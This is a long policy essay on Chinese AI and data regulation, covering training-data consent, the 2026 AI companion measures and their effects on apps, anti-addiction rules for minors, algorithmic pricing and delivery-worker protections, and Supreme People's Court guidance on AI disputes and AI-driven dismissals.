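The DiDi case can be used to support reading Chinese privacy law either as protection for citizens or as a tool of national security. Brussee, in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector*, called the case the first time the CAC had "shown its teeth" as a guardian of citizens' personal data, but thought the real motive was national security.

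There is a good case that the consumer protection is real. The privacy law gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them, and most of the violations in the DiDi decision would be serious invasions of privacy in any country. One of them was reading passengers' clipboards, which a government interested only in its own secrets would have had little reason to object to.

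The law protects people much more from companies than from the state. State bodies must stay within their legal powers when they handle personal information, but people can hardly challenge an agency's use of their data if they don't know it has the data, and the usual remedy is for a higher authority to order a correction. The CAC punished DiDi for analysing passengers' journeys without telling them, but the police can obtain records of the same journeys from the company.

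These readings are compatible, because a law can be strict with companies and do little to restrain officials. But they lead to different predictions when privacy conflicts with another government goal. The DiDi case doesn't test this well, because privacy and national security both counted against the company. The consent rules for AI companions are a better test, because they would protect users but slow an industry that the state is trying to build.

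### Faces

In March 2025, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on facial recognition that took effect on 1 June. A business that relies on consent must get separate consent for face scans, and it cannot make a scan the only way to verify someone if another method would work. Face data should normally stay on the device that captured it. An organisation that stores face data on at least 100,000 people must file with the provincial CAC office. The rules ban facial recognition equipment inside private spaces such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets.

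Most of this applies the 2021 privacy law to one technology. It includes that law's rule that cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs. The public-security condition restricts shops and property managers much more than the police.

The rules also exempt facial recognition research and algorithm training, but developers must still follow the privacy law when they train on photographs of people. So regulators wrote the rules mainly for the use of the technology and left its development to the general law.

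### Training data and prompts

Article 7 of the generative AI measures requires training data to come from lawful sources, and it requires consent or another legal basis for any personal information in that data. The lawful-source requirement was not new, since the Data Security Law already barred anyone from collecting data by theft or other illegal means.

Article 11 of the measures covers what users type. Providers must not collect unnecessary personal information, illegally keep prompts that could identify a user, or illegally pass those prompts to others. A company has to consult the privacy law to find out what is illegal. The article does not settle whether the company may train its next model on the prompts.

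Technical standards have mostly settled that question in the companies' favour. They let companies collect conversations for training by default as long as users can opt out, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026). A 2024 TC260 document suggests the opt-out switch should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

The draft AI companion measures of December 2025 would have reversed this default by requiring providers to get each user's consent before training on that user's conversations. Singer and Sheehan expected this to be "a major blow", since almost all the companies train on user conversations. In February 2026 they said the provision was a prime candidate to be softened or removed.

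They were right. The final measures, issued in April, require separate consent only for sensitive personal information in the conversations, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The privacy law already required this, so the final clause adds little for companies that already complied. Providers must still encrypt conversations and control access to them, let users copy and delete them, and generally get explicit consent before sharing them with third parties.

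This result fits the second reading of privacy law better than the first, because the CAC gave up a protection that was burdensome for the industry and that the state had no obvious security reason to keep. But it is a single case, and the CAC kept the protections that were less burdensome for companies.

### What a company must do to train on its users' chats

Suppose a company in Shanghai runs a general chatbot and a companion app and wants to train a new model on conversations from both. One user has mentioned her diabetes, pasted in a friend's phone number and uploaded a plan of the power station where she works.

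| Source of the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | Explain the training and get consent; get separate consent to use the health details; remove the friend's number or find another legal basis for using it; get a parent's consent for users under 14 |
| Data Security Law | Protect the stored chats; check whether the plan is important data and, if so, assess and report the risks |
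| Generative AI measures | Use lawful sources; avoid collecting unnecessary personal information |
| Generative AI standards | Let users switch off training on their chats |
| AI companion measures (companion app only) | Get separate consent for sensitive information; encrypt chats; let users delete them; check training data regularly |
| Export rules | Check whether an assessment, contract or certificate is necessary before sending chats to engineers or servers abroad |

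The standards let users opt out of having their chats used for training, but the privacy law requires informed and explicit consent, and not opting out is a weak form of consent. A company can try to meet the law's requirement by asking for consent when people sign up. If it decides only later to train on chats, it needs to ask again.

Sensitive information is harder to handle. The company has to scan the conversations to find the diabetes details before it can get separate consent for them. It could ask every user for separate consent, filter out sensitive passages or leave the chats out altogether. People tell a companion app about illness and other private troubles, so even the softened rule could affect a large share of its conversations.

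Removing a chat after training is even harder. The privacy law gives people a right to deletion, but where deletion is technically difficult, a company may keep the information if it does nothing except store and protect it. It is unclear whether running a model that has already learned from the chat counts as further use.

None of these duties would stop the police from obtaining the stored chats under the Data Security Law. The older rules also were not designed for AI agents that read data from a user's other apps.

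### The November 2026 draft

The National Data Administration, set up in 2023 under the NDRC, published draft opinions on data rules for AI on 26 November 2026 and allowed comments until 6 December. Jiemian News (2026) printed all twelve points. The draft's stated purpose is to increase the supply and quality of data for AI.

The first four points set out when a company may train on data. A company with the right to use data could train on it as long as doing so broke no law or contract and did not infringe anyone's rights. If a contract did not specify how the buyer may use the data, the buyer could normally train on it. Cloud companies and makers of smart devices would need explicit authorisation before training on data that their business customers generate, whereas the standards leave individual chatbot users to opt out.

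The draft would also reduce the legal risk of buying data. Companies could register their rights in a dataset, and authorities would explore treating the registration certificate as evidence that a buyer had taken reasonable care. Under the ninth point, a company that trained a model on data later found to break the rules would remain liable but could keep its rights in the model, if the law allowed it. Without this provision, one such dataset might put a very expensive model at risk.

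Chinese researchers had already called for a similar approach. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, argued that China's training data was scarce, scattered and often of poor quality, partly because of regulation, and recommended lenient rules for what goes into a model and strict rules for what comes out. The draft largely follows this pattern, though its seventh point still requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent banned content and infringements of privacy or copyright. Companies that do so could have their liability reduced or removed.

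Other policies in 2026 had the same aim. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) describes a government plan, finalised on 8 June, that responds to a shortage of data for robots and other machines. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) reported that a National Data Administration plan would expand the supply and trade of datasets and refine the data rules for AI training.

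Data policy is giving more weight to supply, but the draft does not show that China is abandoning protection. The 2021 Data Security Law had already committed China to promoting the use of data and building a market for it, and the draft's twelfth point requires strict compliance with both that law and the privacy law. For the company in Shanghai, the draft would make it easier to buy business datasets but would change almost nothing in the rules for its users' chats.

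An amendment to the privacy law that let companies train on personal information without consent would be much stronger evidence of a retreat from protection. The ninth point is the one to check in the final opinions, because it does not say whether a company could keep a model trained on illegally collected personal information. The choice of agencies also matters for the continuity claim. The draft makes the National Data Administration and the NDRC responsible for coordinating the work and does not mention the CAC, which still enforces most of the personal information rules that the draft leaves in place.

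## Addiction and minors: from video games to AI companions

The consent clause that the CAC softened in April 2026 is part of a rule mainly about addiction. China had been trying for almost twenty years to stop children from spending too long online, starting with video games, when the CAC extended the effort to AI companions. The gaming rules introduced identity checks, spending caps and fixed hours for children. All three now appear in some companion apps, and the gaming rules offer some evidence of how well such tools work.

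### Limits on play, 2007 to 2021

In April 2007 the press regulator and seven other bodies ordered online game companies to install an "anti-fatigue" system. Players under 18 earned normal rewards for the first three hours, half for the next two and none after five, but could keep playing. Players registered with an identity number, but companies could rarely tell whether the number belonged to the person playing. A child could avoid the reduced rewards by borrowing a parent's number or switching to another game.

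In 2019, the National Press and Publication Administration set fixed limits on minors' video gaming. From 1 November, minors could play for 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Children aged 8 to 15 could spend at most 50 yuan at a time and 200 yuan a month, and those aged 16 and 17 could spend twice as much.

The regulator tightened the limits again on 30 August 2021. Minors could play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in a normal week. Every online game also had to connect to the regulator's system for checking names and identity numbers, so companies could no longer rely on the details players entered.

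### Did the limits work?

David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). Their records came from Unity, a company whose software runs many mobile games, and covered more than 7 billion hours of play on over 2 billion accounts in China. They compared how often accounts played heavily before and after the limits took effect, defining heavy play as about four hours a day on six days in a week.

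Heavy play did not fall after the change. In any given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change as meaningful, so they did not count this as a real increase. A further check that included the 2021 limits did not alter the result.

The study is seriously limited because its records do not show players' ages. The limits applied only to minors, but the data also include adults. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of playing time on its Chinese games in September 2020. If their share of heavy play in Unity's data was similar, ending all heavy play by minors would have lowered the total by only about 6 per cent, and a small rise among adults could have offset that. The study is therefore good evidence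 that heavy gaming did not fall much overall, but weak evidence about whether it fell among minors.

Tencent's later figures suggest a large effect. Minors' share of playing time fell to 0.7 per cent in September 2021, the first month of the three-hour limit. But Tencent can count only the minors it identifies, so a child who plays on a grandparent's account appears in its figures as an adult. The 2021 limits probably reduced play on accounts registered to children, but it is not known how much of that play moved to other accounts. This matters for AI companions because their age checks have the same weakness.

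### Minor mode

The revised Law on the Protection of Minors, in force since June 2021, also required livestreaming, video and social media services to offer controls on time and spending. The State Council's regulation on protecting minors online, in force since January 2024, turned these controls into a "minor mode", a restricted version of an app with suitable content and limits on use and payments. The CAC's August 2023 draft guidelines for this mode proposed daily limits of 40 minutes for children under 8, one hour for ages 8 to 15 and two hours for ages 16 and 17, with no use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

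Minor mode is usually weaker than the gaming limits. Game companies must apply the limits to everyone registered as a minor, whereas Singer and Sheehan describe minor mode as a setting that mobile internet providers must offer and parents can turn on.

### Why regulators turned to chatbots

Article 10 of the 2023 generative AI measures requires providers to take effective steps to prevent minors from relying too much on their services or becoming addicted to them. It does not specify what those steps are. Singer and Sheehan call it a vague clause with no follow-up enforcement.

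Regulators acted against companion apps before they had a special rule for them, but mostly over sexual content. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic material, and Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind another app, Zhumengdao, in June 2025 over content harmful to minors. Neither case required a new theory of harm, because the same content would have been illegal on a website.

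Emotional dependence became a separate concern in 2025. In September a Chinese standards body listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Singer and Sheehan say Chinese policy discussions often cited the American case of Character.AI, a chatbot company that a mother sued after her teenage son's suicide.

The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025, and over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The survey shows only what children said they preferred. It does not show that chatbots made them withdraw from other people, since children who were already lonely may seek out chatbots.

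At the same time, the government wanted the industry to grow. The State Council's "AI+" plan of 2025 called for faster development of companion AI. Beijing News' *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) reports that when the CAC explained the final measures, it cited possible uses in caring for children and keeping older people company. The CAC also cited risks to minors' health, information security, users' lives and ethics. Both aims help explain the changes to the draft.

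### The draft and the final measures

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, according to its official notice. It issued the final measures on 10 April with the NDRC, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an English translation of the draft. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated the full official text of the final measures into Japanese.

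| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication and interacts emotionally with people (Art. 2) | Adds that the emotional interaction must be sustained; excludes customer service, question answering, work, education and research tools that do not provide it (Art. 2) |
| Two-hour reminder | After two hours of continuous use, a prompt to pause (Art. 17) | After every two hours, a reminder to watch the time (Art. 18) |
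| Reminder that the user is talking to AI | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence (Art. 16) | General duty to inform users; pop-up or similar on signs of dependence (Art. 18) |
| Detecting dependence | Providers must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene (Art. 11) | Providers need a way to warn of dependence and must act when they find it (Arts. 10, 18) |
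| Self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; provider contacts guardian or emergency contact (Art. 11) | Provider offers help or takes other necessary steps, and contacts guardian or emergency contact (Art. 13) |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship at any age under 18 (Art. 12) | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other covered services under 14 (Art. 14) |
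| Contacts at registration | Guardian and emergency contact for minors and elderly users (Art. 11) | All users give necessary details, such as age and a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 12) |
| Elderly users | No simulation of their relatives or of people with specific relationships to them (Art. 13) | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt help; no ban on simulated relatives (Art. 15) |
| Fines set by the measures | None (Art. 29) | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases; up to 200,000 yuan if users' life or health suffers (Art. 30) |

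The narrower scope probably matters most to the industry. Almost any chatbot can sound human and respond to a user's feelings, so the draft could have covered all of them. The final measures list exclusions, but these apply only while a service does not provide sustained emotional interaction. A writing assistant that remembers a user's troubles and comforts her every evening could therefore be covered, whatever its developer calls it.

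The two-hour reminder applies to everyone. Sixth Tone reported that it applies only to users who seem dependent, but Article 18 has no such condition. The reminder is milder than the gaming limits, because an adult or a teenager can dismiss it and continue. California's companion law requires a similar reminder every three hours, but only for users known to be minors.

The draft's rules on dependence would have required companies to keep judging their users' emotional state. The final text drops that general duty, which also lessens the conflict with privacy. However, companies still need some way to notice dependence in order to warn users about it, and Article 23 makes identifying users in extreme situations part of the security assessment. The practical difference may therefore be smaller than the change in wording.

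The human takeover requirement was a bigger burden because a large service would have needed trained staff ready to join conversations at any hour. Singer and Sheehan also report an objection from Jeremy Daum of Yale that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation that a distressed person thought was private could make the crisis worse. However, a chatbot left to handle the crisis alone could miss the danger or respond badly. The final measures still require providers to act, but let them choose how to intervene. The CAC has not said why it made the change.

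The final measures are stricter for minors than the draft in one way and looser in another. The draft would have allowed a 16-year-old to have a virtual girlfriend with a parent's consent. The final measures forbid this even with consent, but allow the same teenager to use other companion services without it. It is unclear from the text whether a virtual best friend counts as an "intimate relationship".

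This rule also removed guardians' power to have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had described how a parent might email a company and have it erase years of conversations that a 16-year-old relied on for emotional support. Parents can still receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

Elderly users gained the most freedom between the draft and the final measures. The draft would have stopped an app from playing a widow's late husband, while the final measures allow it if the company provides the required guidance and warnings. Article 6 encourages companion services for older people, and the draft's ban would have fit poorly with that aim. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and that more than half of the elderly live without their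 children. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises the measures for identifying vulnerable people by age alone and proposes also considering their mental state.

The CAC removed several costly or intrusive duties that would have applied to adults, but it did not relax the rule on the most sensitive issue, children's virtual romances. It also added fines, though they are tiny for a large company. These changes suggest that protections for minors are more likely to survive consultation than general duties on the industry, although one rule is not enough to establish a pattern.

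The measures are also the strongest test so far of the continuity claim. Article 1 cites the 2024 regulation on minors online as a legal basis, and minor mode, guardian controls and spending limits come from the older rules for games and apps. The measures add protection for adults against a product's emotional appeal. Gaming limits never applied to adults, but Article 8 forbids providers to flatter users of any age excessively in ways that create emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. The 2022 algorithm provisions already banned algorithms that induce addiction, but Article 8 goes further by restricting how a company may design a product's personality.

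### What counts as emotional interaction

Everything in the measures depends on a term that they define only loosely. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who belongs to the standards committee TC260, proposed a test while the CAC was revising the draft. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, the test has three criteria:

1. The AI has a function for recognising emotions, and it is switched on.
2. What that function detects affects the AI's replies.
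3. The AI replies in a "structured empathetic style".

A conversation that meets any two of the three conditions counts as emotional interaction. A companion app that notices sadness and responds tenderly meets all three. A chatbot that is polite to everyone but does not track emotions meets at most the third, so the rule would not cover it. The rule would let regulators judge each conversation by what the system does, without first deciding whether the product is a "companion".

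An AI cannot meet the second criterion of Hong's test without also meeting the first, so any system that adjusts its replies to a detected emotion passes, even if its tone is cold. That could include a bank's customer-service bot that recognises anger and apologises. The final measures would normally exclude such a bot because its emotional interaction is not sustained, but Hong's test has no such condition. It may also be hard to say whether a language model's emotion recognition is "switched on", since a model can respond to sadness in a message without a separate function for detecting it.

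By February 2026, TC260 had called for submissions for a standard to accompany the measures, but companies still lacked clear thresholds when the measures took effect. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026) that no numerical standard existed for "inducing addiction" or for the point at which a company must intervene. Zhang considers the word "sustained" the key to separating companions from tools. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, was less sure that this line would work in practice. He told National Business Daily (*AI拟人化新规正式落地*, 2026) that people understand "emotion" differently and that some firms would rather suspend a service than risk crossing the line.

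### The shutdowns of July 2026

The companies behind three of China's biggest chatbots shut down their custom characters. Tencent closed Yuanbao's on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba closed Doubao's and Qwen's on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. The companies called these characters "agents", although many were companions with a name, a personality and a memory. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security, though only some of them used the characters.

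Doubao's notice attributed the closure to a "product function adjustment", but outsiders gave more specific reasons. A content-safety specialist told Southern Metropolis Daily, in *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即* (2026), that the companies had not finished the new security assessments. Zhang thought the main worry was that a tool might end up providing emotional companionship, and that platforms had too many user-made characters to check individually. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, pointed to the combination of long-term memory and a set persona in an interview for Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that vague wording made the rule more restrictive in practice than its text required.

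ByteDance stayed in the companion business, however. Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang, a ByteDance app built around role-play. An AI compliance researcher interviewed by Southern Metropolis Daily saw this as a way to limit the risk to ByteDance's main chatbot if Maoxiang gets into trouble with regulators.

The closures hurt some users. In *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), China News Weekly interviewed a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She had cloned his voice and entered his life story and their memories into a Doubao character. Four days after she finished, she learned that the character would disappear. She said she felt she had lost him a second time. The final measures do not prohibit such a character for an adult. Doubao let users view and save their conversations until 15 October, while Qwen cut off access at once.

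Other users moved to different apps. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) found them discussing how to transfer a character's personality to another app, while smaller companies bought advertisements to attract them. Just Security warns that this could leave regulators watching for harm after it has happened, which the new rule was meant to avoid. The apps that gained these users are therefore a better test of the measures than the apps that shut down their characters.

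### Age checks and paid features

Beijing Daily tested several companion apps as the measures took effect and published the results in *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026). EVE accepted only adults and checked every user's identity. MoMood required adults to enter a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's telephone number. Zhumengdao, Maoxiang and Xingye let new users start chatting without an immediate identity check. When the reporter claimed to be 13 in a chat with a Maoxiang character, a warning about minors appeared, but the reporter could close it and continue. Article 14 requires providers to switch identified minors to minor mode, so if the company had identified the user as a minor, a warning the user could dismiss fell well short of the requirement.

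Users who entered minor mode faced much stricter limits. Xingye barred minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., the same hours as in the CAC's 2023 draft guidelines. Zhumengdao allowed them 40 minutes a day, reminded them to rest every 15 minutes, and capped payments at 50 yuan at a time and 200 yuan a month, the amounts set for 8- to 15-year-olds in the 2019 gaming rules. The companion measures contain no such figures. Companies seem to have used numbers that regulators had already approved elsewhere, and a forecaster could have guessed them from the gaming rules.

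Minors were discussing online how to use a parent's identity card to verify themselves, a familiar way around the limits. Some hoped that apps would not ask for a face scan. Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, suggested that apps look for accounts active mainly after school and during holidays, and occasionally run face checks on users whose age was in doubt.

Companies also have a financial reason not to discourage heavy use. On Xingye, after just over ten exchanges, a character offered the Beijing Daily reporter a secret document that cost about 4 yuan to open. Further payments unlocked a confession of love, a diary and the character's "current status". MiniMax, which owns Xingye and its overseas version Talkie, earned 18.75 million dollars from the two apps in the first nine months of 2025, or 35.1 per cent of its revenue. Article 10 forbids companies to make addiction a goal of the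 service, but it does not specify whether selling a story in instalments counts as doing so. Zhang Shule wants regulators to extend the anti-addiction system for games to companion characters and to suspend designs that start free and then charge to continue.

Enforcement has concentrated on the apps with the most obvious violations. EchoMe left the app stores after Southern Metropolis Daily exposed its sexual content and weak age checks in May, and it was still absent in late July. An analyst quoted by the newspaper said Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 AI characters. But another app the newspaper had exposed had added identity checks and still listed sexualised characters after 15 July, including one written as a minor.

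On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month national campaign on protecting minors online, which Southern Metropolis Daily covered in *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). The first stage's targets included AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. In the second stage, inspectors were to check how apps verify users who enter or leave minor mode, and whether the mode itself has addictive features. The games regulator responded to similar weaknesses by requiring companies to use a national identity system and cutting children's hours. If the CAC finds that minors still get past the checks easily, the next step is more likely to be compulsory identity checks for every companion app than a time limit for adults, which China has never imposed on games.

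## Economic harm: prices, workers, fraud and jobs

A companion app that charges 4 yuan for a secret document raises a question about addiction and an older one about how sellers may treat customers. Chinese regulators often place such complaints under the very broad phrase of disrupting economic order. The 2019 content provisions ban rumours that disturb economic order, and the algorithm provisions forbid platforms to "disrupt economic and social order", in the translation used in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). Neither text defines the phrase. Most of the detailed duties come from general statutes on advertising, competition, consumer protection, fraud and employment, which apply to factories and shops as well as websites.

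### What the phrase has covered online

False advertising caused a public uproar in 2016, when a college student died after a medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine, and a government crackdown followed. In March 2018 state television accused ByteDance's news app Toutiao of showing users dubious medical advertisements, and in April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. The advertisements were only part of the reason, because regulators had also been criticising Toutiao for vulgar content.

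Fraud is mainly a matter for the police and the courts, but a 2022 statute on telephone and online fraud also requires telecoms companies, banks and internet platforms to help detect and stop scams.

The largest case of unfair competition involved Alibaba, China's biggest e-commerce company at the time. Since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden merchants on its platforms to open shops on rival platforms or join their promotions, and it used data and algorithms to enforce this. On 10 April 2021, during a wider crackdown on technology companies, the market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), more than twice DiDi's fine. The regulator used the Anti-Monopoly Law rather than an internet law. The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids a company to abuse a dominant market position and allows fines of 1 to 10 per cent of a year's sales. Alibaba's fine was 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019.

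The final algorithm provisions also forbid using algorithms for monopoly or unfair competition. The CAC's draft of August 2021 had no such clause, and Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably asked for it when it became a co-signatory.

The provisions also ban "unreasonable" price differences based on users' characteristics. The Chinese term for this practice, *dashuju shashu* (大数据杀熟), means roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers". For example, a travel app might learn that a passenger rarely compares fares and show her a higher one. The privacy law had banned unreasonable differences in automated pricing four months earlier, but neither text defines "unreasonable". A discount for new customers might be acceptable, but charging a passenger more because she doesn't compare fares probably would not be.

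The ban does not seem to have ended price discrimination. According to an October 2026 commentary in the state newspaper Guangming Daily, *以法治划定算法应用边界 以伦理确立算法向善坐标* (2026), detailed consumer profiles have made the practice harder to notice. The commentary does not measure how common it is, but it shows that a state newspaper still considered it a problem more than four years after the algorithm provisions took effect.

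### From a magazine article to Article 20

Sheehan traced the provisions' clause on workers to a magazine article. By 2020 about 6 million people in China delivered restaurant food, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98 per cent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated the pay for each trip. As the companies competed, they often tuned the algorithms to cut delivery times and pay as far as possible.

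In September 2020, *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publishing house, published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet their deadlines. One rider had seen a bus kill another at a junction but did not stop because his own order was late. The article relied heavily on Chinese labour sociologists who had surveyed delivery workers for years.

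The article spread quickly and made the public angry at both companies. Ele.me let customers offer to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time. Many commentators objected that this only shifted the burden to customers. State media joined the criticism, and a prominent television anchor demanded that the platforms treat workers as "people, not machines".

The government responded on 7 July 2021, when the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The agencies also asked for a minimum income for workers and wider insurance coverage.

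The CAC's August draft of the algorithm provisions included protections for these workers, which became Article 20 of the final text. A platform that schedules work by algorithm must protect workers' rights to pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms that set their orders, pay and hours. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted the clause. The clause took effect eighteen months after the article appeared. The process was probably faster because the CAC was already writing rules on algorithms out of concern about news feeds.

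The authorities were much less receptive to the workers' own protests. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes. In January 2021 an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser.

There is little evidence on whether drivers' conditions improved. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan claims in its public filing in the algorithm registry that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. But a company's description of its own software is weak evidence about accidents, hours or income, and Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work remained gruelling and precarious. The wording is also vague, so Meituan has to decide for itself what "moderate" means, whereas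 a game company can check its product against a limit of three hours a week.

### Cloned faces and the court's 24 articles

AI has made it easier to impersonate someone the victim trusts. A seller can clone a celebrity's face and voice to promote goods in a livestream, and a caller can imitate a relative who urgently needs money. The deep synthesis provisions require labels on such material, but a fraudster has no reason to add one. Victims therefore depend more on the police and the courts.

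On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its first general guidance on AI disputes, the 24-article *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). Under Article 4, people can sue anyone who, without their consent, uses AI to create and use a recognisable digital likeness of them or trains a model on their voice to produce a recognisable imitation. Close relatives of a dead person can sue over an unauthorised digital version that harms the person's name, likeness or reputation.

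Under the guidance, customers can also claim punitive damages, which consumer law generally sets at three times the price, if a seller's use of a fake celebrity amounts to fraud. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, said the law could not require every consumer to spot a fake, China Youth Daily reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). A person who appears in fabricated sexual material can ask for an injunction to stop it from spreading while the case is under way.

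The guidance is a policy document, not a new law. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, it guides judges in applying existing statutes and has considerable practical authority. The court could have chosen a formal judicial interpretation, but those are meant to last and take a long time to draft, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026). The articles on crime create no new offences, so cloning a relative's voice to obtain money remains ordinary fraud.

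Article 3 decides who has to prove what. Chinese civil law has three main forms of liability:

- **Fault liability:** the victim generally has to show that the defendant was at fault.
- **Presumed fault:** the defendant has to show that it was not at fault.
- **No-fault liability:** the defendant is liable even if it took reasonable care.

The court made fault liability the general rule for AI unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges must consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what precautions the developer took and whether the user could foresee the harm. The court explained that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is still young, Zhao reports. The court's president, Zhang Jun, had similarly told the legislature in March that judges had respected the "margin for error" in technological innovation, according to *China’s top court says it treats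 AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026).

The same leniency appears in Article 7, on harmful answers from chatbots. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a shopkeeper, he can notify the company, giving his real identity and initial evidence. The company is liable for the harm if it does not then promptly stop the model from repeating the claim. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), published in the court's newspaper, compares this to the "safe harbour" rule for websites that carry other people's posts. Yet the generative AI measures treat the same company as the producer of everything its model generates. A chatbot company therefore has more protection against a shopkeeper's lawsuit than against a CAC inspection for banned political content.

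Under Article 6, training on personal information that is already lawfully public is generally not an infringement if it stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not clearly refused. Uses that significantly affect someone still need consent. The privacy law already had the same basic rule for public information, and the court has now applied it to AI training. Article 6 does not cover users' private conversations with a chatbot.

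### Copyright

The court did not let companies escape copyright liability by blaming the AI. Judges must assign responsibility according to each party's control over the system and its duty of care, considering who supplied the training data and who profited. A copyright owner must first show that the disputed work was produced by the AI and is substantially similar to the original. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. This burden is significant because outsiders cannot normally obtain that evidence.

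But the court left open whether AI-made works can have copyright and whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, the two questions that matter most to the industry. Li Jian, the head of the court's intellectual property division, said opinions had differed widely during drafting.

A lower court had already answered the first question in one case. In February 2023 a man surnamed Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman. Another internet user cut off his watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. The Beijing Internet Court found that Li had made enough creative choices in his prompts and settings for the picture to count as his original work. It included the case in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of "typical cases" on AI. According to the National Law Review, such cases guide judges but are not binding precedents.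 A year later, the Supreme People's Court chose not to adopt the same position.

China's interest in economic growth gives it reasons both to allow and to restrict free use of copyrighted works for AI training. Free use would make models cheaper to build, but China also wants to protect its publishers, film studios and software companies. Courts will probably decide more individual copyright cases before China adopts a general rule.

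### Workers replaced by AI

Internet law has no clear precedent for dealing with job losses. The algorithm provisions protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, but not workers who are replaced by one. Replaced workers have to rely on the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer then owes ordinary severance pay, or twice that amount if the dismissal was unlawful.

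Three published cases from 2025 and 2026 depended on whether adopting AI is such a change. In one, a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009, lost his job in late 2024 after his employer switched to AI, according to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026). Beijing arbitrators found that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the risk on to him. The city's labour bureau published the decision as a typical case in December 2025.

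The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a dispute between an AI company and Zhou, a quality supervisor who earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of language models until the models took over his work. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled that a "major change" typically means something like a relocation or merger, and that the offer was unreasonable because of the large pay cut. It published the case on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day.

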